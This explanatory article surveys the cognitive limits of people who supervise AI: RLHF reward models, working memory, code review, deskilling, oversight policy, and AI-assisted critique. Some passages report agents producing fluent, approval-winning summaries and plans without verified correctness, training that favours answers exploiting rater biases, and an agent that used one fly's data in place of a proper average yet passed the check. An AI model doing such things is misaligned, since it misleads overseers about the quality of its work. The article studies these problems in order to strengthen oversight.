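# Limits of human attention, expression and judgement in supervising AI

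## How AI systems depend on human judgement, and how much a person can hold in mind

Human supervision of AI is the work people do to shape, direct and check what AI systems produce. Anyone who does this work is a supervisor, including a contractor paid to compare two chatbot answers and a programmer who reads code an AI wrote. Companies and lawmakers rely heavily on supervisors. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and developers use human ratings to train language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue it or answer questions).

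How well people can supervise AI is partly a question for psychology, which has measured the limits of memory and judgement since the 1950s. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues complain that cognitive science has had only a small role in how developers build the most advanced systems. They think this is a missed opportunity, because AI now outperforms people in fields such as competition mathematics, where the people who give feedback can no longer tell whether an answer is correct.

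### Four places where people come in

Human judgement reaches an AI system through the ratings developers use in training, the instructions users write, the approvals users give while the system works, and the review of its finished work.

Raters read a model's answers and say which is better, and the developer trains the model on many of these ratings. Instructions, approvals and review come later, in everyday use, especially when people use agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools, for instance to run commands or edit files.

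*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes that everyday work in detail, based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers put much of their effort in before the agent started. Some wrote standing instructions or a list of things the agent must never delete, and many drafted a plan with the agent and cut the task into small pieces. They did much less while the agent ran. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and one had found that an agent rarely gets back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. They talked most about reviewing the finished code. One developer read and approved every line, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all used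 agents regularly, so the interviews probably show better-informed supervision than is typical.

Requiring approval is a stricter form of monitoring. Many agents stop before a step that could do damage and wait for a person to approve it. When nearly all the requests are harmless, the person's attention may fade, which is called approval fatigue.

A mistake does more harm at some of these places than at others. If a user approves a bad command, the damage usually stays within that task. A rater's mistake goes into the model and affects the answers everyone gets. Because of how training works, one slip among thousands of ratings hardly matters, but a mistake that most raters share does.

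### From a rating to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that get high scores from a program trained to predict human ratings. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. In a video game the reward can be the points scored, but nobody can write down a rule for scoring how helpful an answer is. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) proposed learning the rule from people. An overseer compares two short stretches of the program's behaviour and says which is better. The aim is to produce behaviour the overseer prefers while asking as few questions as possible.

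The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method for language models into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a request, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model against the reward model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual set-up for collecting preferences, in which the model writes two candidate answers to one query and a person only has to pick the better one.

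A reward model is a second network, which takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. Developers fit it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where P is the probability that a rater picks A. Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 for A gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. If B leads by 1, the chance that the rater picks A falls to 27%.

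Fitting means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Suppose A leads B by 1, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being picked. Each rater who picks A raises the lead a little, in proportion to 0.27, the probability the formula gave B. Each rater who picks B lowers it in proportion to 0.73. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, these changes cancel out and the lead stays at 1.

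This calculation cannot distinguish a better answer from one that only looks better. Suppose B contains a false statement. Of 100 raters, 40 notice it and pick A, while the other 60 pick B because it reads well. The fitted model will then score B about 0.4 higher than A (the natural logarithm of 60/40). Adding more raters of the same kind would make that figure more precise but would not correct the error.

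In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the usual form, which also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. Without this penalty, training can produce odd text that happens to score well. The paper also notes that one number per answer can represent only preferences that fit a single ranking, so if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores works. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula.

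People read few of the answers that the model writes during this last step. The reward model scores the answers in their place, and it applies whatever the raters tended to reward or miss to answers that no rater saw.

RLHF is no longer the only method developers apply after a model's basic training. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert counts it as one of three. Instruction tuning teaches the model the format of requests and answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used for tasks where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics. RLHF covers style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. Human ratings therefore now matter most on tasks where no program can check the answer and the rater has no answer key.

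### How much a person can hold in mind

To compare two long answers, a rater has to keep parts of one in mind while reading the other. That takes working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep active and use at one time. Readers rely on it even to connect a pronoun with a noun from earlier in the sentence. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, information in working memory lasts roughly 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses it.

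The best-known estimate of how much a person can hold in mind is seven items. It comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), although a good part of that paper is about how finely people can judge a single quality. In one experiment that Miller reviews, listeners heard tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second and had to name each by its number. They never confused two or three tones and seldom confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. However many tones they heard, listeners could reliably sort them into only about six classes. They could distinguish about five classes of loudness and four of saltiness, and the mean over all the qualities on Miller's list was 6.5.

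Judging a second quality added less information than judging that quality alone. Listeners conveyed 2.5 bits of information when they judged only pitch (one bit is a choice between two equally likely options) and 2.3 when they judged only loudness. Those who judged both at once conveyed 3.1 bits, not the full 4.8. A rater who has to judge accuracy, tone and completeness together may face a similar limit, though these experiments didn't test judgements of prose.

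The span of immediate memory, the longest list that a person can repeat back, was also about seven items. Miller suspected that the match was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence" rather than a sign of one law behind both results.

For memory, the estimate of seven was too high, because people group what they hear. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, defines a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with other chunks in use at the same time. Someone who sees no pattern in the letters FBICBSIBMIRS has to remember twelve items, but someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS can repeat all twelve letters by holding four chunks.

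Cowan reviewed experiments in which people had little chance to group or rehearse items. In some, participants saw more items at once than anyone could take in. In others, they kept repeating a single word while the list was presented. In a third kind, researchers looked for the number of items at which errors and response times jump. The average across these methods was about four chunks, and most estimates were between three and five.

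Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, still put the limit at three or four. They cite experiments in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair of words. Psychologists disagree about what kind of limit this is. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two theories. In the slot theory, memory has about four slots and loses whatever does not fit. In the resource theory, all items draw on a shared resource, so each new item makes the rest less precise. A reviewer with too much to remember would forget a condition entirely under the slot theory, but would remember it vaguely and perhaps wrongly under the resource theory.

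A supervisor has to keep items in mind and also work out how they bear on one another, which is harder. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain, 2005) tested this second ability by giving 30 academics and graduate students bar graphs of invented data, with unfinished sentences to complete. In a simple problem, people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. Harder problems added variables, each with two values, that altered this difference in turn, up to a total of five variables. Because the effect of each variable depended on the others, participants could not work through a problem one piece at a time.

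Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three variables and four, and at five, participants did no better than chance. They noticed that they were failing. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, quotes remarks such as "I just lost track". Participants had the graphs to look at, so forgetting the data probably didn't cause the result. They lost their grasp of how the variables fitted together. The study tested only thirty people on one sort of puzzle, which is limited evidence for a general law, and Halford and his colleagues deliberately chose material that blocks the shortcuts people normally take. But the participants had experience with this sort of data, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain the collapse at five.

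A statement from the University of Queensland (2005) about the study warns that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves out some aspects, and so make the wrong decision. The risk is greatest under time pressure and in unusual combinations of circumstances.

### How experts get around the limit

Chess shows how experienced people cope with more than four things at once. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, a master can put back far more of the pieces than a beginner can. According to *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Herbert Simon and William Chase proposed that masters hold no more chunks, or familiar groups of pieces, than beginners, but that each of their chunks contains more pieces. When experimenters scattered the pieces at random, which broke up the familiar groups, the masters'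 large advantage disappeared.

Experts still remember material from their field better than novices do when it is scrambled, although textbooks tend to say that this advantage disappears. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 28 samples with 903 participants from chess, music, programming and other fields. Expertise correlated at .41 with recall of scrambled material, or at .29 after correcting for weak results that tend to go unpublished. In the programming studies, which showed people the lines of a program in random order, the correlation was .36. Experts probably do better because a few small patterns survive the scrambling by chance, and they know more of these patterns.

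Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch argued in 1995 that chunks only partly explain expert memory. In their theory of long-term working memory, experts learn to use long-term memory to extend their limited short-term memory. Through practice they build a retrieval structure, which is a stable set of cues, and they link new information to those cues quickly enough to retrieve it when they need it. Some of the strongest evidence comes from two ordinary college students who trained themselves to repeat lists of digits many times longer than the usual seven. Critics answer that memory for chess positions fits the theory badly, and that the term "retrieval structure" combines several different things. Whichever side is right, the skill comes from long practice with one kind of material.

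People lose most of that benefit when the material is unfamiliar, and agents produce a lot of unfamiliar material. Programmers know which parts of their own code belong together, but when they review an agent's code they may have to work that out line by line, even if they know the language just as well. One developer who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues called their understanding of such code "very surface level", and another compared reading it to reading somebody else's handwriting.

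### A code change with five conditions

Suppose that an agent rewrites the code with which an online shop retries card payments, and a reviewer must decide whether a customer could now pay twice. Five facts matter:

1. whether the bank's confirmation can get lost after the bank has taken the money;
2. whether two workers, copies of the program that run side by side, serve the same queue of orders;
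3. whether the lock that reserves an order for one worker can run out too early;
4. whether a second attempt carries a new request number;
5. whether the bank discards a request whose number it has seen before.

No single yes-or-no answer determines whether the shop can charge the customer twice. A lock that expires early is harmless if there is only one worker. The bank's filter protects the customer only if the request number stays the same, and a new number does harm only if the first payment went through. Of the 32 possible combinations of answers, 15 let the shop charge the customer twice.

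A payments specialist would split the problem into two questions. The first is whether a second attempt can follow a successful payment, which depends on the confirmation, the workers and the lock. The second is whether the bank would charge for that attempt, which depends on the request number and the filter. Each question stays within the limit that Halford and his colleagues found, and the customer pays twice only if both answers are yes. Many specialists would skip these steps because they know the whole arrangement under one label, "safe to repeat".

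Now suppose that the agent's version keeps the request number in the memory of the worker that created it. A second worker cannot read that number, so it generates a new one. Whether the number changes now depends on whether a second worker stepped in, so a person can no longer answer the two questions separately. The label "safe to repeat" becomes misleading because it hides this new dependence. *Planning Following Stroke* illustrates the general point with speed. A driver can read speed off a dial as one number and forget about distance and time, but cannot tell from that number alone how speed would change if either of them did.

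In real code the five facts would also be in different places, perhaps a settings file, the worker program and the bank's documentation. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, tested how well reviewers find faults scattered in this way. In 2017, 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. Some of the planted faults could be found only, or much more easily, by combining several parts of the code. Reviewers found on average 35% of these scattered faults in one large change (0.70 of 2) and 21% in the other (0.64 of 3). For the other faults the rates work out at 35% and 41%, so the scattered faults were clearly harder to find in only one of the two changes.

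Forty-five of the participants also took a test of working memory. Their scores correlated modestly with the number of scattered faults they found (0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1) and hardly at all with the number of other faults. Baum and colleagues suggest, from the pattern of the data, that a reviewer needs a good working memory to find many scattered faults, but that having one does not guarantee success. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a paper on code review, also lists large changes and changes across several files among the demands that often exceed working memory.

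A careful reviewer of the payment code would write the conditions down. A program could quickly try all 32 combinations once somebody had worked out which five facts to combine. Under time pressure, it is easier to check whether the tests pass, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers who treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is the simplified version of the task that the Queensland statement warned about, and it works only if someone wrote a test for the combination that causes the damage.

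### Where other limits strike

The payment reviewer had one task and no distractions, knew what the shop wanted, and dealt with nobody who had a stake in the verdict. Supervisors often lack some of these advantages.

Divided attention causes harm mainly when people approve requests or review work. A person who watches several agents, or who turns to a permission request in the middle of other work, has to bring the details of the task back into working memory, and may skip this step if the request looks routine.

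Difficulty putting knowledge into words affects instructions most. A developer may know exactly what the payment code should do and still leave out the rule about request numbers because it seems too obvious to mention. Ratings are less affected, since a rater can prefer one answer without being able to say why, but raters face the same difficulty when a developer asks them for written reasons.

Bias and manipulation affect ratings first. Voudouris and colleagues list several known distortions of judgement, such as letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate or settling for the first option that seems good enough. They argue that these distortions enter the feedback developers use to train their models. Training then favours answers that exploit them, even if nobody intended it. Bias and manipulation can also affect reviews when an agent summarises its own work, and approvals when the agent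 words the request.

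## The case for designing the supervisor's job around human limits

Researchers disagree about how to deal with these limits. Some would give supervisors AI help, and others would leave routine checks to machines. The oldest answer comes from people who study pilots and plant operators. They think supervisors fail mainly because engineers design the machine first and give the person whatever tasks are left over, and that a better-designed job would prevent most of the failures.

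### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation", a paper about industrial machinery. Engineers automate as much of a job as possible, often because human operators make mistakes, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, and an operator who rarely touches the controls also loses track of what the plant is doing. So the more reliable the machine is, the less prepared the operator is when it fails. The failures are also likely to be difficult ones, because the machine handles the easy cases.

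Bainbridge also noticed that the first supervisors of automated plants had done the work by hand. They relied on skills they had learned that way, which their successors would never acquire. Programmers who learned to code before agents existed are in much the same position today.

The behavioural scientist Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example. The autopilot cut out, the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, and the pilot put the aircraft into a stall. Cognitive skills may be especially fragile. According to Trattner's (2026) review of the research, in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, pilots in automated cockpits mainly lose cognitive skills, such as navigating and recalling procedures. Supervising an AI system depends almost entirely on cognitive skills.

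### How supervision might wear down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the irony to agents and go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising an agent erodes the abilities that supervision needs, such as critical judgement and awareness of what the system is doing.

The user of an agent has to get the task done and guard against harm at the same time. To approve a step properly, the user must know the agent's plan, what it has done so far and what the step could break. This information is in a log that grows faster than anyone can read it. People who can't keep up start to approve whatever comes with a fluent explanation. They get less practice at searching the log and doubting the explanations, so they are less likely to catch the next error.

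Mitchell and colleagues think the damage could also spread through training. Developers judge agents partly by how users respond to them, and may train later versions on those responses. Suppose a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads well. The developer counts the approval as a success, and training makes such plans more common. The agent's summaries become more confident and its plans simpler, and the next supervisor finds it even easier to approve them without thinking. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer measures approval but wants correct work that somebody has checked.

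The reward-model formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. In the earlier example, 40 raters in 100 noticed a false statement, and the model scored the faulty answer about 0.4 higher than the sound one. If fatigue reduces the number who notice to 30, that lead roughly doubles, to about 0.85 (the natural logarithm of 70/30). However, Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not report measuring it in any deployed agent.

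### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors get worse without AI after working with it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, when working without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI system that flags suspicious tissue, the doctors found one in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

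*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that each doctor had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. But this was a simple before-and-after comparison, and differences in the patients or the season may have caused the fall. Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised thousands of times. The researchers suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. That would be a lapse of attention, which is probably easier to reverse than a loss of ability. In another long-term study, doctors kept up their unaided detection rate after a similar system was introduced.

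Randomised experiments are better at showing cause, but they are short. Lenharo reports one by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a larger experiment with fraction problems, in which 191 people could ask an AI for answers and 163 worked alone. The experimenters then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The people who had had access to the AI did worse and gave up more readily.

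Neither experiment shows that people lost a skill they once had. Trattner points out that someone who scores below a group that practised without AI may simply have learned less. The closest evidence of real forgetting comes from a 2018 study, also reported by Lenharo, of accountants who had used an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they could no longer do several routine parts of their work.

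Some studies find no harm, and the design of the tool seems to matter. Trattner cites an experiment on decision-making in which AI help improved immediate results and had no detectable effect on later skill. In another, high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did worse afterwards than students who had no AI, but a tutoring version that guided students through the work largely avoided this. The mathematics experiment is probably the best support for the redesign position, because changing how students used the AI removed most of the harm.

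Employers may not notice when skills are missing. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, against 3.86 for those who never asked. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the gap is weak evidence that AI help reduced skill. But the AI users solved an average of 0.22 more puzzles a minute with help than they later did without it. A manager who judges supervisors by their AI-assisted work could therefore overestimate how well they would work without it.

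Losing a skill may not matter when a machine replaces it completely. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to. His example is less reassuring about supervisors, who need to understand the work for as long as they have to judge it.

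None of these studies followed people who supervised agents for months, so the claim that supervision itself wears people down is an inference from related cases. It is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the slogan implies.

### The job as people do it now

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers about how they currently oversee AI agents, and distinguish four kinds of work: setting limits, planning, monitoring and review. Review is laborious partly because developers felt they had to read everything again after each correction, since an agent that fixes one fault may change other parts of the code.

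The developers relied on four shortcuts. They treated passing tests as proof of correct code, took the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, skimmed its output for anything odd, and trusted it on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said they had reviewed every line and it all "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

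Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying of these habits, because people then check least where they are least able to spot an error. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than a person can follow, not as laziness. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) analysed developers' discussions on Reddit and found similar ways of saving effort. Developers concentrated on planning, had other agents do some of the supervising, and saved the instructions they kept repeating so they could reuse them.

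In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe an error that such shortcuts could miss. They observed a computational biology lab that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare the speed of fruit flies when a small light was on and when it was off. The agent should have worked out an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead it picked one fly and used its data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer was within the permitted range and looked like a success. The team discovered the substitution only when it reviewed the agent's steps. Passi and Singh quote the verdict that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same method would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly.

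Reviewing the steps can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words.

Passi and Singh conclude that supervisors can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of what it is doing and have enough control over it. Companies tend to provide controls, such as a pause button or an approval prompt, because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Without such an account, supervisors may not know when to intervene, and the controls are then little help.

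The same lab has an example of a better aid. In one task, the agent had to work out from video when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looks at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one curve should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, the researcher can see at a glance that something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot replaces a long log with one relationship, which fits easily in working memory. However, some errors leave the plot looking plausible. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, and an agent that overlooks this when it moves data between them will attach every label to the wrong video frame without visibly disturbing the pattern.

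### What the redesigned job would include

Mitchell and colleagues list many measures, which overlap with proposals by Hallsworth and by Passi and Singh. The main proposals address different human limits.

| Measure | What it involves | Limit it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate friction | The supervisor records a view before seeing the agent's, or must answer a question before a risky step, such as what evidence would change the decision | People tend to accept the first answer they see |
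| Aids to regaining awareness | The agent shows related changes together, and the supervisor can click on a result to see the steps behind it | People lose track of work they did not do themselves |
| Rotation, shifts and breaks | Supervisors move between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI | Attention fades over long sessions |
| Practice without AI | Experts regularly do the underlying work themselves | Skills fade without use |
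| Planted errors | The employer inserts known faults and counts how many the supervisor catches | People may not notice that their judgement is slipping |

Some of these measures help one supervisor and burden another. Hallsworth distinguishes people who have too much to check from people who have so little to do that they stop paying attention, and warns that both can happen to the same person on the same day. An extra question before each risky step may help a bored supervisor pay attention but adds to the load of an exhausted one. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers that linked a high degree of oversight to 12% more mental fatigue. The survey also suggested that productivity may fall once people use four or more AI tools at once. A survey can't show that the oversight caused the fatigue, but the result fits Hallsworth's proposal to limit how many systems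 one person supervises. Dashboards for people who run several agents are another response to overload.

Breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when the supervisor's judgement is already failing. But planted errors have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results against staff. Reviewers might also learn to look for the kinds of fault their employer plants and miss others. Most of the measures come from research on other sorts of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues call for studies of how well the measures work with agents.

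### Should institutions have to prove that oversight works?

Stricter critics want evidence of that kind before anyone relies on a human supervisor. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued this in 2022 in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms". He examined 41 policies and found that they were based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms, although research suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies ask.

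Green thinks rules that require human oversight do harm because they make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can buy a faulty system, put an official in charge of checking it and call the arrangement safe. When the system hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Green would instead require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

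In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also worry that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That would give Green's agencies something to measure, but a trial can easily miss rare harms. If a system makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 decisions, a trial of 1,000 will probably contain none. Planting errors could make a shorter trial informative, if they resemble the real ones.

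Green's position also allows for the conclusion that no design will be good enough and the agency should not use the system. Plans for improving the supervisor's job tend to leave this out. The conclusion is easier to apply to a government department than to a programmer choosing a coding agent, because nobody else has to approve the programmer's choice.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

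Hallsworth complains that the Act does not address whether supervisors will have the skills, attention or motivation for this. The complaint is wrong about skills, because Article 26 requires organisations to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it is fairer about attention and motivation. Neither article specifies what share of errors a supervisor must catch, so an organisation could comply without producing the evidence that Green wants.

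These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The law firm VdA gives the new date for high-risk AI built into products as 2 August 2028. Ordinary coding agents belong to neither group, so Article 14 will do little for most developers who use them.

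### The cost in speed

People use agents to save time, but nearly everything in the table takes time. Passi and Singh accept that an agent loses much of its practical value if the user has to review every action. A developer who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues complained that checking each step "is not scalable if I have to move fast".

Defenders of redesign answer that supervisors should save their attention for the decisions that need it. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps in an afternoon. A supervisor who gives each step 30 seconds spends 100 minutes without thinking hard about any of them. If the agent may take 190 harmless steps without asking, the supervisor can spend five minutes on each of the other ten and still save 50 minutes.

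This works only if someone can tell beforehand which steps matter. The agent in the fly experiment went wrong while calculating an average, a step few people would think to flag. Errors also take longer to find as agents improve. If an agent makes a mistake in one task in 20 and each review takes 15 minutes, a reviewer who misses nothing spends five hours for every mistake found. At one task in 1,000, it takes 250 hours. Hallsworth mentions a paper that similarly concludes that more accurate AI costs more to supervise, so a less accurate system may sometimes be the rational choice.

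Rotation and practice without AI take up working hours, however well an employer arranges them. Airlines pay for regular pilot training because a crash does so much harm. A team building a prototype has much less to lose, and the developers in the interviews already checked their prototypes lightly. The case for redesign is therefore strongest where mistakes are expensive or impossible to undo.

Even there, companies may be slow to act on their own. Passi and Singh observe that the market often rewards agents that finish work smoothly over agents whose work people can inspect, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. A company that adds friction could lose customers to one that doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues mostly urge developers and employers to adopt their measures voluntarily, but this competitive pressure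 is a reason for rules that bind every company.

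## The case for extending human judgement with AI help

Shifts, breaks and better screens help supervisors use the judgement they already have, but they don't teach a reviewer medicine or make a 600-page report readable in an afternoon. Researchers who want to give supervisors AI help think people must go on deciding what counts as good work, while AI systems do the searching, reading and arguing that people lack the time or knowledge to do. This plan still relies on human judgement, and Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked whether people judge well enough for it to work.

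### Are people good enough judges?

Irving and Askell, then at the AI company OpenAI, start from the premise that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers have to learn them by asking people. They give four reasons why the answers may be wrong. People answer quickly and with biases. They may lack the necessary knowledge, such as the medicine and law needed to decide whether an injury was malpractice. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more computation than a mind can do. And in matters of custom, such as how much money to return to someone who trusted you with it, the right answer varies between communities and may depend on how the question is worded.

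Irving and Askell think the right answer is the one a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and their biases pointed out to them. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Human judgement can remain the standard even though it is often mistaken, because the aim is to get closer to what the judge would say under better conditions. Irving and Askell admit that real people's values may not be consistent enough for this to be well defined.

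AI help could also make judges worse. Judges who change their minds when shown their own biases would become more accurate, but those who enjoy having their prejudices confirmed would hear more arguments that confirm them. Irving and Askell therefore suspect that help improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the verdicts of those below it. They call this only an intuition, and they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

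"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed testing debate between AI systems through experiments with people in every role, because AI systems at the time could not argue a case in ordinary language. Research on forecasting gave some hope that developers might find or train "superjudges" for these debates. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, and a short training in probability improved people's forecasts even a year or two later.

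### Five bottlenecks

AI systems have since become far more capable, but the people who judge them have not. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that the central task is to amplify human supervision so that it stays reliable as AI work becomes too hard for experts to judge unaided. They name five bottlenecks.

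Human judgement is biased and depends on context. For example, the workshop proposal by Voudouris and colleagues mentions that an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer. Values are also plural and contested, so two careful raters may disagree because they want different things. Supervisors have limited attention and can review only so much work in a given time. A less familiar problem is people's limited ability to reason about counterfactuals. To judge whether an agent chose well, a supervisor has to work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently, which nobody can observe. Expertise is also a bottleneck, because people cannot verify work they do not understand.

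AI help is better suited to some limits of human supervision than to others. More checking will not settle a dispute about values, and Irving and Askell expect such disputes to persist even after ideal reflection. When one arises, they would have the AI system choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people deliberate.

For the other bottlenecks, AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes a common strategy of reducing a hard problem to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. These methods are called scalable oversight. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "amplified oversight" in *Human-AI Complementarity*, because "scalable" can also mean simply checking more outputs.

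### Written critiques

The simplest method is to give the rater a list of possible faults. A model writes an answer, such as a summary of a news article. The same model or another one then writes a critique, pointing out, for example, that the summary reports a profit where the article's third paragraph reports a loss. The rater reads that paragraph, decides whether the critique is right, and rates the summary. Saunders, Yeh and Wu (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write such critiques by imitating examples.

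Critiques mainly save attention, because the rater reads one paragraph with a specific question in mind. They can also reduce the load on working memory by putting two distant passages side by side. The code reviewers in the study by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had to do this themselves.

The method assumes that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. This seems right for the payment code described earlier. Few reviewers would notice unprompted that a second worker generates a new request number, but most could confirm it once a critic had told them where to look. The assumption is weaker when the fault has no definite location. A critic cannot quote a consideration that was left out, and the drawbacks of a plan may take years to appear.

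A more basic objection is that critiques determine what the rater looks at. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models have relevant knowledge that they do not express as critiques, and a rater could easily take a lack of criticism as approval. They measure this problem by comparing how well a model distinguishes good answers from bad ones with how well it points out faults. If it reliably prefers the better answer but cannot name what is wrong with the worse one, its critiques are leaving something out. However, the comparison cannot reveal faults that the model does not recognise at all.

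Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out in *AI safety via debate* that a critique can also be wrong, and that the rater may be no better at spotting its errors than those in the original answer. They propose letting another system answer the critique.

### Splitting a question into parts

Another method divides a question until each part is small enough for one person to answer. In iterated amplification, the best-known version, people break a hard question into easier ones, answer those and combine the answers. Developers then train a model to give answers consistent with the results. The trained model can help answer the parts in the next round, so each round can handle harder questions than the last.

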